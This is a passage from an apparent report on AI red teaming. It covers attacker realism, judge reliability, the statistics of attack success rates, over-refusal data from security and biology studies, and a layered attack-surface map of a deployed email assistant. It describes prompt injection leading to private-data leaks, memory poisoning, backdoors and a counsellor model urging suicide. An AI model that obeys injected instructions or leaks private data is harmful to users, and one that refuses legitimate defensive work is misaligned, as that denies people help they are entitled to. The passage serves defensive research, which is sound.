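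Microsoft's experience with newer systems is similar. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones in their operations, and sometimes better. Handwritten jailbreaks also spread much more widely on internet forums than the character strings that optimisation software produces. In one operation, the team used handwritten prompt injections to learn about a system's internal functions, get it to write a script that used them, and then extract private user data. None of the steps required a gradient, but the team had to understand how the parts of the system fitted together.

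A red team that tests only sophisticated attacks can get a falsely reassuring result. A defence against thousands of tiny, calculated changes to a logo may do nothing about a page that leaves the logo out. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues compare the six most studied kinds of attack with the way people use AI in practice. They make the broader criticism that researchers often study models in isolation, while deployed models sit inside larger systems.

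Later evidence partly supports the finding. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran seven detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023 and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages used simple tricks, such as changing a logo's colour or removing it. Others closely imitated genuine logos and screenshots, or exploited the way a detector works, such as by leaving out the login form it relied on. Leaving out a form takes no mathematics, but it may take some knowledge of the detector, so a simple attack doesn't necessarily come from an ignorant attacker. Ji and colleagues also fooled several detectors with their own calculated changes to logos. Sophisticated attacks can therefore work, but how often criminals use them remains an open question.

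A phishing page that evades the detector must also fool the person who sees it. Yuan and colleagues showed web pages to 470 people, half of whom saw ordinary phishing pages and half pages altered to evade detection. Participants spotted altered pages made by real criminals more easily than ordinary phishing pages. They knew they were looking for fakes, so they probably did better than they would at home. Still, a red team that counts every evasion as a success would overrate an attack that most victims would recognise.

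All this phishing evidence concerns classifiers, and most of it dates from 2023 or earlier. Extending it to chatbots and agents rests only on analogy and on what Microsoft's testers report from their own attacks. The economic argument for expecting simple attacks could also weaken. Sinha and colleagues note that criminals already use AI to automate parts of their attacks, and if a complicated attack becomes as easy as stretching a logo, there is no reason to expect criminals to avoid it. It makes sense to test simple attacks first and then move on to complicated ones.

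### Do testers find what attackers would find?

Much of the confidence that people place in red teaming rests on an argument that they seldom spell out: testers who think like adversaries will find what adversaries would find. For that to be true, testers would need to

1. want roughly what attackers want,
2. keep trying for as long,
3. know as much about the target and the crime, and
4. understand the languages and cultures in which attackers and victims live.

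The people Inie and colleagues interviewed mostly had motives unlike a criminal's. They were curious, they were having fun, or they worried about what would happen if nobody tested these models in public. Some played games such as getting a chatbot to explain how to raise the dead. Others wanted a job, or attention online, where one participant's joke reached 100,000 people. A swindler wants an answer that works on one victim after another, and doesn't care whether it is funny or original. A method that someone discovers for fun will also work for a thief, so the difference in motive matters mainly for what testers look for and when they stop. Hobbyists stopped when the output was "good enough", but a swindler keeps going until a victim has paid.

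Testers' limited patience is a bigger problem. Apart from the professionals, most participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. If a weakness shows up once in a thousand independent attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905), while an attacker whose software makes 5,000 has less than a 1% chance of missing it (0.999^5000 ≈ 0.007). Automation helps red teams make more attempts, at least for attacks that a program can both run and score.

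Testers may know more about models than attackers do, but less about crime. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that employees who test their own company's products usually understand the technology but may have little training in languages, history, law or ethics. In the phishing contest, though, knowledge of phishing produced the best results. Yet Inie and colleagues cite a study of 92 people in which users without special training jailbroke language models, although those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to do better. A company can also show its testers the system's hidden instructions or turn off a filter, which most attackers can't do, so in this respect a test can be harsher than a real attack.

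The match is probably worst in culture. Of the 28 people in the interview study, 24 were men, partly because only four of the twelve women and other non-male practitioners whom the researchers approached agreed to take part. Gillespie and colleagues fear that AI companies will repeat the mistake of social media companies, which at first had their own engineers and other staff judge harmful posts and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities.

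Language adds to the difficulty. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The later training, which included safety, was only in English, but refusals carried over "surprisingly well" to the other languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they don't know whether this holds for languages with less text to train on. What counts as harmful also varies from place to place. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) favours recruiting people who are themselves the targets of stereotypes, since they know the harm from experience. Gillespie and colleagues see the value of this but warn that asking marginalised people to act out their own marginalisation can become exploitative.

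If a tester with an ordinary user's access finds a weakness, an attacker could find it too, and the company should act on it. But when testers find nothing, the company has learned only that people with their motives, time and background didn't find a weakness, and it should be slow to assume that attackers are like them.

### Users who mean no harm

Most of a product's users aren't attacking it, so tests that only imitate attackers leave them out, however good the imitation. An adversarial user keeps changing the request until the model gives in, while a benign user asks once, in ordinary words, and may believe the answer. Tests for benign users therefore need ordinary requests from believable people. Gillespie and colleagues give the example of someone with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice. When testing for attackers, a tester asks whether anyone can produce the failure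 at all, because a determined person will look for it. For benign users, the tester mainly wants to know how often the failure happens without anyone trying to cause it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues think an accidental harm is probably worse than the same harm forced by an attacker. They don't argue for this at length, but the interviews by Inie and colleagues help to explain it. They observe that someone who goads a model through twenty turns of conversation is unlikely to be shocked when it says something vile, whereas someone who asked an innocent question has had no warning. One participant, who was testing a model meant to act as a counsellor, described some everyday problems, and it suggested that he kill himself. As a tester, he could treat this as a finding, but a person who had come for help might not have been able to.

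The comparison seems right for insults, bad advice and disturbing images, which harm the person who sees them. It holds less well when the harm falls on someone else. If a model reveals a stranger's medical records or gives real help with a weapon, the person who forced it to is more likely to use the result than someone who came across it by accident. Inie and colleagues make a related distinction between the person who prompts the model and the person whom the output affects. They also point out that a leak of sensitive information is still a serious risk even if it takes the user twenty turns to get it.

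A single incident can involve both attackers and ordinary users. One participant described a website that wrote and illustrated stories for children. Somebody used prompt injection to make it show pictures of beheadings. A test of ordinary use might find only charming stories. A test for attackers might record that the injection worked, but to understand how bad the problem was, a team also had to notice that children could see the attacker's pictures.

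### The cost to testers

Testing for either kind of user can be unpleasant. Gillespie and colleagues describe how a red teamer may in a day have to play a harasser or a trafficker, invent a plan such a person might follow, and read the results closely to judge how harmful they are. One red teamer they quote said, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." When an attack succeeds, the red teamer has more disturbing material to read.

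Gillespie and colleagues compare this with content moderation, the job of removing violent and abusive posts from social media. Some moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and several have sued their employers. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) cites research showing that repeated exposure to such content harmed moderators and crowd workers. Unlike moderators, red teamers help to create the material they see. This could lead to "moral injury", the distress people feel after acting against their own moral code. Gillespie and colleagues also mention a possible "loss of self", which researchers have described in undercover police officers.

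Direct evidence about red teamers' mental health is scarce. Gillespie and colleagues' paper is an essay rather than a study, and it uses no internal information from Microsoft, where all four of them work. They cite one study of people who handle harmful content for AI companies, which found that red teamers, moderators and data labellers face similar psychological difficulties. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) also argues largely from comparable professions and calls for more empirical research. In February 2026, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming* still described research on red teamers' mental health as limited, including research on how the risk varies with the severity of the content. It is reasonable to believe the work harms some people, but nobody can say with much confidence how many or how badly.

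Employers and organisers can help protect testers by warning them about what is coming, encouraging breaks, and letting them refuse a subject or choose one they can tolerate. Microsoft's team says testers need mental health support and ways to disengage. *When Testing AI Tests Us* recommends "de-roling", a deliberate step out of character after a session. It also suggests making the jobs more secure and presenting the work as part of a mission to protect the public.

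Gillespie and colleagues doubt that offering support is enough. Workers with insecure contracts or strict targets may be afraid to take time to see a therapist, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from describing their conditions. Monitoring workers' moods can turn into surveillance. The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON exercise had therapists on call, but nobody used them, perhaps because nobody was upset or because people were embarrassed to ask. Research on moderators suggests that the company of others who do the same job helps a good deal, but a crowd worker testing alone at home may have no such colleagues.

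Some researchers recommend automation because it could spare people some of the worst material. Gillespie and colleagues worry that it will also make the remaining human work easier to overlook and draw money away from the people still doing it. If software takes the simple cases, those people may be left with the ones that are hardest to judge, which could also be the most upsetting to read. Letting testers avoid subjects that upset them is decent, but unless someone else takes on those subjects, the red team will know least about the harms its members found hardest to face.

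## Where safe behaviour ends and unsafe behaviour begins

A red teamer who gets a chatbot to write a port scanner has to decide whether that counts as unsafe behaviour. A port scanner is a program that checks which entrances to a computer network are open. Security staff use one to find entrances they forgot to close, and a criminal can use the same program to find a way in. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls help with cybersecurity "inherently dual use", because attackers and defenders both start by finding the weakness.

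### One request, three boundaries

The boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour may mean the policy line, which is the written rule about what the developer allows. Suppose a chatbot's policy permits help with port scanning unless the user names somebody else's network as the target. If a red teamer asks for help with a port scan and names no target, the policy allows her request.

They may also mean the line that judges draw in practice. A judge is the person or program that decides whether an output counts as unsafe. Judges don't always know the developer's rule, and those who do may interpret it differently. An automated judge that has learned to associate scanning tools with break-ins might well mark the port scanner as unsafe.

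Or they may mean the point at which the system switches from answering to refusing. This unwritten boundary results from the model's training, the developer's instructions and any filters, and partly from chance. If the red teamer sends the same request in ten new conversations, she might get the program seven times and a refusal three times.

In this invented case, the policy allows the request, but the judge marks answers to it as unsafe, and the system sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. A report based on the judge's verdicts would give an attack success rate of 70%, meaning that the judge marked 70% of the attempts as unsafe. Under the developer's policy, the rate should be zero, and the only mistakes were the three refusals. A developer who trusted the report would make the model worse by training it to refuse more often.

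Published research has made a similar mistake. *Comparison requires valid measurement* re-examined 160 "harmful" prompts that an earlier study had written to break the usage policies of large AI companies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly have led to a violation of OpenAI's policy if a model had complied. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The earlier study had reported that jailbreaks in the political category succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban.

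### Errors on both sides

A system can err by answering a request that the policy forbids (unsafe compliance) or by declining one that it allows (over-refusal). A chatbot that refused every request would avoid unsafe compliance but would be useless.

The harm from over-refusal depends on who is asking. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) argues that in most areas of AI safety, refusing by default does little harm because the people who ask for dangerous detail mostly shouldn't have it. In cybersecurity, the paper argues, the people who ask are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders. If a model refuses to explain how a port scanner works, a developer loses help and a criminal will turn to a more permissive model.

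Some refusals deny people help with legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests made to three language models by American students in a competition to defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, including those they deflected or answered with uselessly vague advice. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (closing off a computer's weak points), 34.3% of requests for help with analysing malicious software, and none of the requests for help with reading activity logs.

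Wording seemed to matter a good deal. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. Saying that the work was authorised also made refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned being on the defending team or taking part in the competition, against 11.6% of the others. When the researchers rewrote the refused requests without those mentions, the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as a sign of an attack because attackers so often make them.

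The study has some weaknesses. Its software detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, and the models date from 2024. Requests that contain the word "exploit" may ask for riskier things than requests that don't, so the vocabulary may not explain the whole difference. The highest figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both a security term and a claim of authority, is very weak evidence because the published percentages imply only about ten such requests.

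It is harder to decide whether a system should believe a user who claims to be authorised. Campbell and colleagues want models to take authorisation into account, as real security teams do. Oathout and colleagues ignore claims such as being a penetration tester and score the request on what it asks for. Both could be right if the proof of authority came from outside the user's message, such as from a verified account.

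Newer models do better on the older tests of over-refusal. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models in August 2026 on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, and found that the classic over-refusal sets were close to saturated, so they are of little use for distinguishing current models. The remaining over-refusal is probably in specialist fields, where legitimate and dangerous work look alike.

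In biology, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set differed only in the target protein. The first target was an ordinary human protein, the second came from a dangerous microbe, and the third was a toxin or came from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Refusal rates across the models ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

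The model that refused 95% of requests must have refused most of those about ordinary human proteins, so calling it the safest would be a mistake. Weidener and colleagues therefore used a second score, which subtracts a model's refusal rate on the harmless requests from its refusal rate on the riskiest ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and one that refuses all of the riskiest requests and none of the harmless ones scores 1. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh in overall refusals.

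This score counts refusing the riskiest requests as correct, which is debatable because those requests still described legitimate research. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests with an openly harmful aim, which any well-aligned model should refuse. Eight models refused these at least 95% of the time, while three refused about 1% of the time. On the riskiest of the ordinary requests, half of the 18 leading models often gave partial help with warnings, which a count of refusals doesn't capture.

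The same study shows how much a system's behaviour can change while the model stays the same. The researchers tried four other versions of the general instructions on five models, using 36 of the prompts. The refusal rates of two Anthropic models varied by no more than 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three models varied by 27 to 87 points. A developer who builds a product on one of those three can't assume that it will refuse as often as the model did in somebody else's test.

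### Scale AI's test of cyber misuse

Oathout and colleagues work at Scale AI, as do the researchers who studied the student competition. In September 2026, Scale sent 1,849 human-written prompts about cyber misuse to six models, and it published the results in November. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each prompt was a single message with no follow-up. An AI judge recorded a violation when a response was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on.

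The leading open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

Scale's method for judging the seriousness of a finding scores the request and the response separately. Graders first read the prompt alone and rate what the user asked for, which Scale calls the "request posture". They do this before seeing the response because a dangerous answer makes an innocent question look malicious, and a harmless answer has the opposite effect. They then rate the "capability uplift", or how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to do. Someone who receives an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who receives working code only has to find a target.

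The two scores together determine the severity. If the request names a victim, the model fails as soon as it describes a method, but it can also fail on a defensive question by providing working attack code. A working scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. A developer whose policy allowed such tools would record no finding in the milder case, so even this careful method depends on the developer's choice of policy.

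Scale's rules also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Its testers write four prompts on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. The published violation rates don't measure wrongful refusals, since a model that refused all 1,849 prompts would have scored a perfect 0%.

Scale sells this kind of testing to AI laboratories, businesses and public bodies, so it has a commercial reason to show that models need it. Scale also applied its own definition of a violation to every model, whatever each developer's policy says. This makes the models easier to compare, but 44% is not the rate at which the open-weight model broke its own developer's rules. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents, the way attackers use them, but these results come from single messages.

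The gap between 44% and under 1% is so wide that judging errors are unlikely to explain it. A difference of a few points between two models would be much less reliable, because judging errors could easily produce it.

### How steady are the judges?

People disagree among themselves about harm. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The raters largely agreed on the mildest prompts and differed most in the middle and upper-middle of the range. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But these traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, while the content of the prompts explained about 27%.

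The same person can also rate equivalent requests differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reanalysed the PluriHarms ratings by comparing each person's scores for prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One rater gave the maximum score to a dangerous request and zero to its equivalent.

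Ghafouri and colleagues found that these errors aren't random, so averaging the ratings doesn't cancel them out. The less consistent half of the raters also gave lower harm ratings, by about 13 points. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The wording result is less certain than these percentages suggest, because it rests on only three pairs of prompts that the researchers themselves considered equivalent. The raters were also judging requests, whereas a red team's judge usually has to assess the answer.

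Red teams increasingly use automated judges because people can't read hundreds of thousands of responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several judges with the majority verdicts of human readers on the same 596 responses. A classifier built for the purpose caught 97% of the responses that people considered harmful, but about one in six of the responses it flagged were not harmful by that standard. Three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. A team could therefore report a very high or a very low attack success rate for the same responses, depending on which judge it chose.

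*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results. The researchers collected 6,642 human verdicts on responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack, and compared them with those of four automated judges. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges often did little better than guessing. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. This attack tries many variations of a prompt and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers, so each extra answer raises the chance of a false alarm as well as the chance of a real failure.

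The title overstates the problem a little. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that any judge can recognise, so the automated judges would have done better on an ordinary mixture of answers. But an attack success rate counts the flagged responses, so errors on those matter most.

More recent models give steadier verdicts. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta used nine frontier models as judges, mainly on questions of safety and offensive content. When they repeated a question or changed something irrelevant, such as the order of two arguments, the judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts. But when they pushed back with scripted objections, the judges changed between 25% and 71% of their verdicts, mostly away from the correct answer.

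Meta's researchers chose borderline items, so these rates are higher than a typical test would produce. Most automated judges also give a single verdict and never have to defend it. The range of 2% to 9% is more relevant for those judges, and it is tolerable if the team is looking for large differences.

The researchers also found that the verdicts most likely to change were those on which the nine models had disagreed at the start. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, however, panels of judges were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong. A red team can reasonably use disagreement between judges to decide which answers a person should read first, but people still need to check some of the answers on which the judges agree.

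### What an attack success rate estimates

This makes it hard to say what an attack success rate measures. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper by six Microsoft researchers, treats the rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a medical trial. Doctors study the patients in a trial partly to learn about a larger group, and a red team tries a sample of attacks to learn about the ones it didn't try.

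To say what the rate is an estimate of, the team has to specify three things:

- the success criteria, which state exactly what kind of response counts as unsafe;
- the distribution of goals, meaning the harmful things that attackers might ask for and how common each one is;
- the conditions, such as what the attacker knows, what access the attacker has and how many attempts the attacker may make.

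The full range of goals and the success criteria together define a true probability that an attack succeeds. Nobody can observe this probability directly. The red team has only a limited list of prompts to represent the goals and a fallible judge to apply the criteria.

According to the paper, two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. "Conceptual coherence" means that the two underlying probabilities are the same kind of quantity, so that comparing them would answer the question. "Measurement validity" means that each rate accurately measures its probability. The dating-app prompt fails the second condition because a model that answers it does nothing the policy forbids.

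A judge can also undermine the second condition without favouring either system on purpose. Let α be the true probability of an unsafe response. If the judge catches a share T of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share F of the safe ones, the expected attack success rate is

Tα + F(1 − α).

The paper gives an example with two equally unsafe systems, each with α = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system's answers, the judge catches 76% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16% of the safe ones, so the expected rate of responses judged unsafe is 0.46. On the second system's answers, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the expected rate is 0.60. The second system looks considerably more dangerous, although only the judge's mix of mistakes differs. The paper cites an earlier study that found such a difference in practice. Judges often mistook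 one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models.

Conceptual coherence can fail even when the judge is perfect. One study compared two jailbreak methods on a version of Meta's Llama 2 and reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. For the first method, the researchers collected 392 responses to each prompt, 8 at each of 49 settings, and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful. For the second, they collected only one response to each prompt. If a prompt has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful response on each attempt, the chance of at least one in 392 independent attempts is about 98% (1 − 0.99^392). So the comparison can't show which method is better. Microsoft's researchers liken it to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

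They then tested how much repetition could achieve by itself. They gave a smaller version of Llama 2 160 plain prompts, with no jailbreak, and collected 50 responses to each, with the model set to choose its words more randomly than usual. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response was judged harmful. In the study that had supplied the prompts, the most successful of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap may mean nothing. Anyone who claims that a sophisticated jailbreak works should show that it beats asking the plain question repeatedly.

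### Two systems with the same average

The number of attempts also matters because a red team that tries each prompt only once can't tell whether every prompt sometimes draws an unsafe answer or a few prompts always do. Suppose two systems each give an unsafe answer on 10% of single attempts. In the first, every prompt has a 10% chance of drawing an unsafe answer. In the second, a tenth of the prompts always draw one and the rest never do. The red team will report the same 10% for both, apart from sampling error.

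Suppose the team tries each prompt ten times, in separate conversations. If a prompt fails with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In the first system, about 65% of the prompts (1 − 0.9^10) fail at least once. In the second system, the figure is still 10%, because the other prompts never fail.

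The table adds a third system, which fails half the time on a fifth of the prompts and never fails on the rest. Its average failure rate is also 10%.

| System | Fail on a single attempt | Fail at least once in ten | Fail all ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails with probability 0.1 | 10% | 65% | Almost 0% |
| A tenth of prompts always fail | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A fifth of prompts fail half the time | 10% | 20% | 0.02% |

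The middle column matters most to an attacker who needs only one harmful answer and can keep trying. *The Great Pretender* (2026) recommends the stricter count in the last column, where an attack succeeds only if it works on every attempt, because a high score then shows that the attack is reliable. The system in the top row is the worst of the three by the middle column and the best by the last.

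The developer would also fix the two systems differently. In the second system, the developer can find the bad prompts by trying each one once, then look for what they have in common. The first has no especially bad prompts, so the developer would have to make the model more reliable everywhere or add a filter that checks its answers. A threshold like OpenAI's, which requires certain attacks to work at least half the time, would exclude every report about the first system.

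Real models seem to fall between these extremes. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the amount of randomness in word choice. Most prompts got the same kind of response every time, usually a refusal. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% got a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers.

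Some of this variation came from the judge. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, one automated judge found a mixture for 32% of the prompts and another found one for 27%. The least stable prompts for this model were requests for copyrighted material, such as passages from books, and 89% of these fell below Larsen's threshold for stability. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm did. As described earlier, practitioners had trouble deciding whether song lyrics violated copyright, so the model's responses may vary most where people haven't agreed on what it should do.

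Small models might be less consistent than leading ones, but leading models are still sometimes inconsistent. Jordan tested six models, including several frontier systems. When a model refused a prompt that wasn't plainly harmful, Jordan sent it the same prompt four more times in new conversations. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 prompts drew both refusals and other replies.

A team can allow for this without making thousands of attempts on every prompt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that each prompt has its own probability of failure and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. A team can fit the curve to a small number of attempts per prompt and use it to estimate the attack success rate after many more. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the assumed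 curve matches the real probabilities, and a small sample will miss most of the very rare failures, which can still matter in a widely used product.

The boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour is a matter of probability, because the chance that a system behaves unsafely varies with the request and the conditions. An average failure rate hides this variation. A rate of 10% can mean that every request fails one time in ten or that a tenth of requests fail every time. A red team that tries each prompt ten times can at least report how many prompts failed never, sometimes or every time, along with the policy it applied and how often its judge agreed with people.

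## The attack surface of a deployed AI system

The attack surface of a deployed AI system is all the points at which someone can influence the system or extract something from it. Many published failure rates come from simple tests in which a tester types a prompt and a judge reads the answer. A deployed system can go wrong in many more places, because it may also read documents that strangers wrote, keep notes from old conversations and call other programs, and it runs on computers that somebody has to maintain.

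An attack surface is a property of the system and doesn't depend on who might attack it, whereas a threat model describes who might cause harm and their aims, means and access. The inbox is part of the email assistant's attack surface because strangers can write to it. The scammer, who has an email account and wants users to click on a bad link, is part of the threat model. Adding a dishonest employee to the threat model doesn't change the assistant, but the red team then has to examine parts of the surface it could previously ignore, such as the server settings.

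The harm surface is all the harms the system could cause, including those that need no attacker. For example, the assistant could leave a hospital appointment out of a summary, and the user could miss it. Hamin and five co-authors deliberately left such failures out of NIST's March 2025 taxonomy. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to consider them, along with slower effects such as changes in users' habits and in people's jobs. A team that searches only for ways an attacker could get in will miss most of these harms.

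Red teams start in different places. Google's AI red team first decides who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, and then works out what they would target (Fabian and Rosenblatt, *How Google Does It*, 2026). The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has eight phases, with planning and reconnaissance first and attack surface mapping third. Either order can work, but an attacker profile is of little use without a list of what that attacker could reach.

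### From the model to the people who run it

The attack surface of ordinary software consists mainly of the operating system, programming errors and the interfaces through which programs exchange requests. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) adds data, models and prompts for AI systems. Dividing the surface more finely, into ten layers, makes it easier to see who can influence what.

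Anyone who supplied the model's training data or helped to train it can influence the model. Slipping bad examples into the data, which is called data poisoning, can make the model's answers worse or plant a backdoor, a hidden response to some trigger. An outsider who can only send questions may still be able to extract training data, because models memorise parts of it. The model's abilities also affect its attack surface. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a large model may understand instructions in an encoding such as Base64 when a small one can't, so testing the small one for encoded attacks would probably waste time. They also found that the larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family were generally better at following instructions, which may make a model easier to jailbreak.

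The developer's staff write the standing instructions, often called the system prompt, which tell the model what its job is and what to avoid. Anyone who gets into the configuration can change these instructions for every user. Ordinary users can't normally edit them, but can sometimes get the model to reveal them. A leak does little damage if the text only describes the model's job, but a lot if it contains a password.

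Anyone who can open the product can supply user input, and for a public chatbot that means nearly everyone. Users can attempt jailbreaks or send requests in bulk, which can run up the operator's costs, disrupt the service for other people or help a competitor copy the model. Each medium that the system accepts gives attackers a separate route, as Microsoft's team found with the model that refused typed requests but often complied with requests written inside a picture.

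Many systems also search a store of documents and add the relevant passages to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can add to the store can influence the answers. That might include every employee, every customer who files a complaint or, if the system searches the web, everyone with a website. The best-known attack is prompt injection, which Microsoft's team has used in various operations to change a model's behaviour and extract private data. A retrieved document can also do harm if the information in it is wrong.

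Some systems keep notes between conversations, called memory, which can be influenced by the user and by the writer of anything the system reads. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of risks for AI agents, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) warn that a poisoned memory can change an agent's behaviour long after the original conversation, and give an attack on Gemini's memory as an example. Testers could easily miss this if they open a new conversation for every attempt, which is good practice when measuring a failure rate.

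A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that checks a calendar or runs code. The developer chooses the tools, while administrators and users grant their permissions. An attacker who can steer the model through another layer can use those tools and permissions. OWASP calls this danger "excessive agency" and attributes it mainly to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. For example, an assistant that only needs to read documents may also have permission to delete them.

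Output handling is what other software does with the model's reply, such as displaying it, storing it or running it as code. Anyone who can influence the input can influence the reply, so a program that runs replies without checking them may give that person control of the computer. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an attack of this type on AutoGPT, an early agent.

Hosting covers the servers, networks and accounts that keep the system running. Intruders attack these in the same ways they attack any company's computers. Microsoft's outdated video component was a weakness of this kind. A break-in could expose stored conversations or let the intruder replace the model.

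Suppliers may provide the model, the training data, the software libraries and the connectors to other services. A supplier, or someone who has broken into one, can change the product without touching the developer's own code. Harguess and Ward recommend starting with an inventory of every component, known as an AI bill of materials. It might show that the model relies on a library with known flaws, or that the training data came from an unverified source. The inventory quickly goes out of date for agents that add connectors while running.

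The last layer is the people who operate the system, including administrators, support staff and anyone who approves an agent's actions. An attacker can deceive or bribe them, and they can also make damaging mistakes on their own. Majumdar and colleagues cite research suggesting that most AI experts don't consider the risk from insiders, but Google's team includes malicious insiders among the attackers it imitates.

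Some security specialists think nearly all the important weaknesses are outside the model. Van Tuyl (2026), of the consultancy SpecterOps, argues this in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*. Most of the firm's findings are familiar mistakes, such as giving a chatbot more access than it needs. SpecterOps mainly tests products built around somebody else's model, so it is unlikely to find many flaws in the models themselves. But Google builds its own models, and its team has reached much the same conclusion. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and able to act. Both judgements are about security. A model can cause other kinds of harm without being able to act, for example by giving reckless advice to a grieving person.

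### A map of the email assistant

Microsoft's email assistant example has one attacker using one route. The table extends the example to map the attack surface of an assistant that can only read the mailbox and write a summary for its owner. "Trust" means how much the contents of each entry point should influence what the assistant does.

| Entry point | Who controls it | Trust it deserves | Possible impact |
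|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming message | Anyone who knows the address | None, beyond being text to summarise | Malicious link in the summary, or a message misreported |
| Attachment | Anyone who knows the address | None, beyond being text to summarise | The same, or an attack on the software that opens the file |
| User's request | The user, or someone who has taken over the account | High, within the user's own permissions | An intruder gets a quick digest of private mail |
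| Standing instructions | The developer's staff | Full | Every user's summaries change at once |
| Access key to the mailbox | The user grants it and the hosting company stores it | Full | A thief reads the mail without using the assistant |

The model receives the text from the first four rows as one input, so deciding not to trust attachments has little effect unless other software enforces that decision. The summary also makes the scam more convincing, because users may be less wary of a link in their own assistant's summary than of the same link in a stranger's email.

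If the developer now lets the assistant send messages, the entry points stay the same, but the two that strangers control become much more dangerous. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to assume that a model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output, and that a model given private information will output that too. In the first version of the assistant, arbitrary output means a bad summary, which normally only the user sees, but in the second it means any message to any address in the user's name. Since the mailbox is full of private information, a stranger's email could make the assistant send some of it to the stranger without the user clicking on anything. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite a comparable attack, EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data silently.

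The harm also reaches more people. A colleague has good reason to trust a message from the user's account. The colleague's own assistant might trust it too, and could pass the attacker's instructions on. Replies to the assistant's messages become a new way to attack it, and so does the address book, because anyone who can alter an entry can redirect what the assistant sends.

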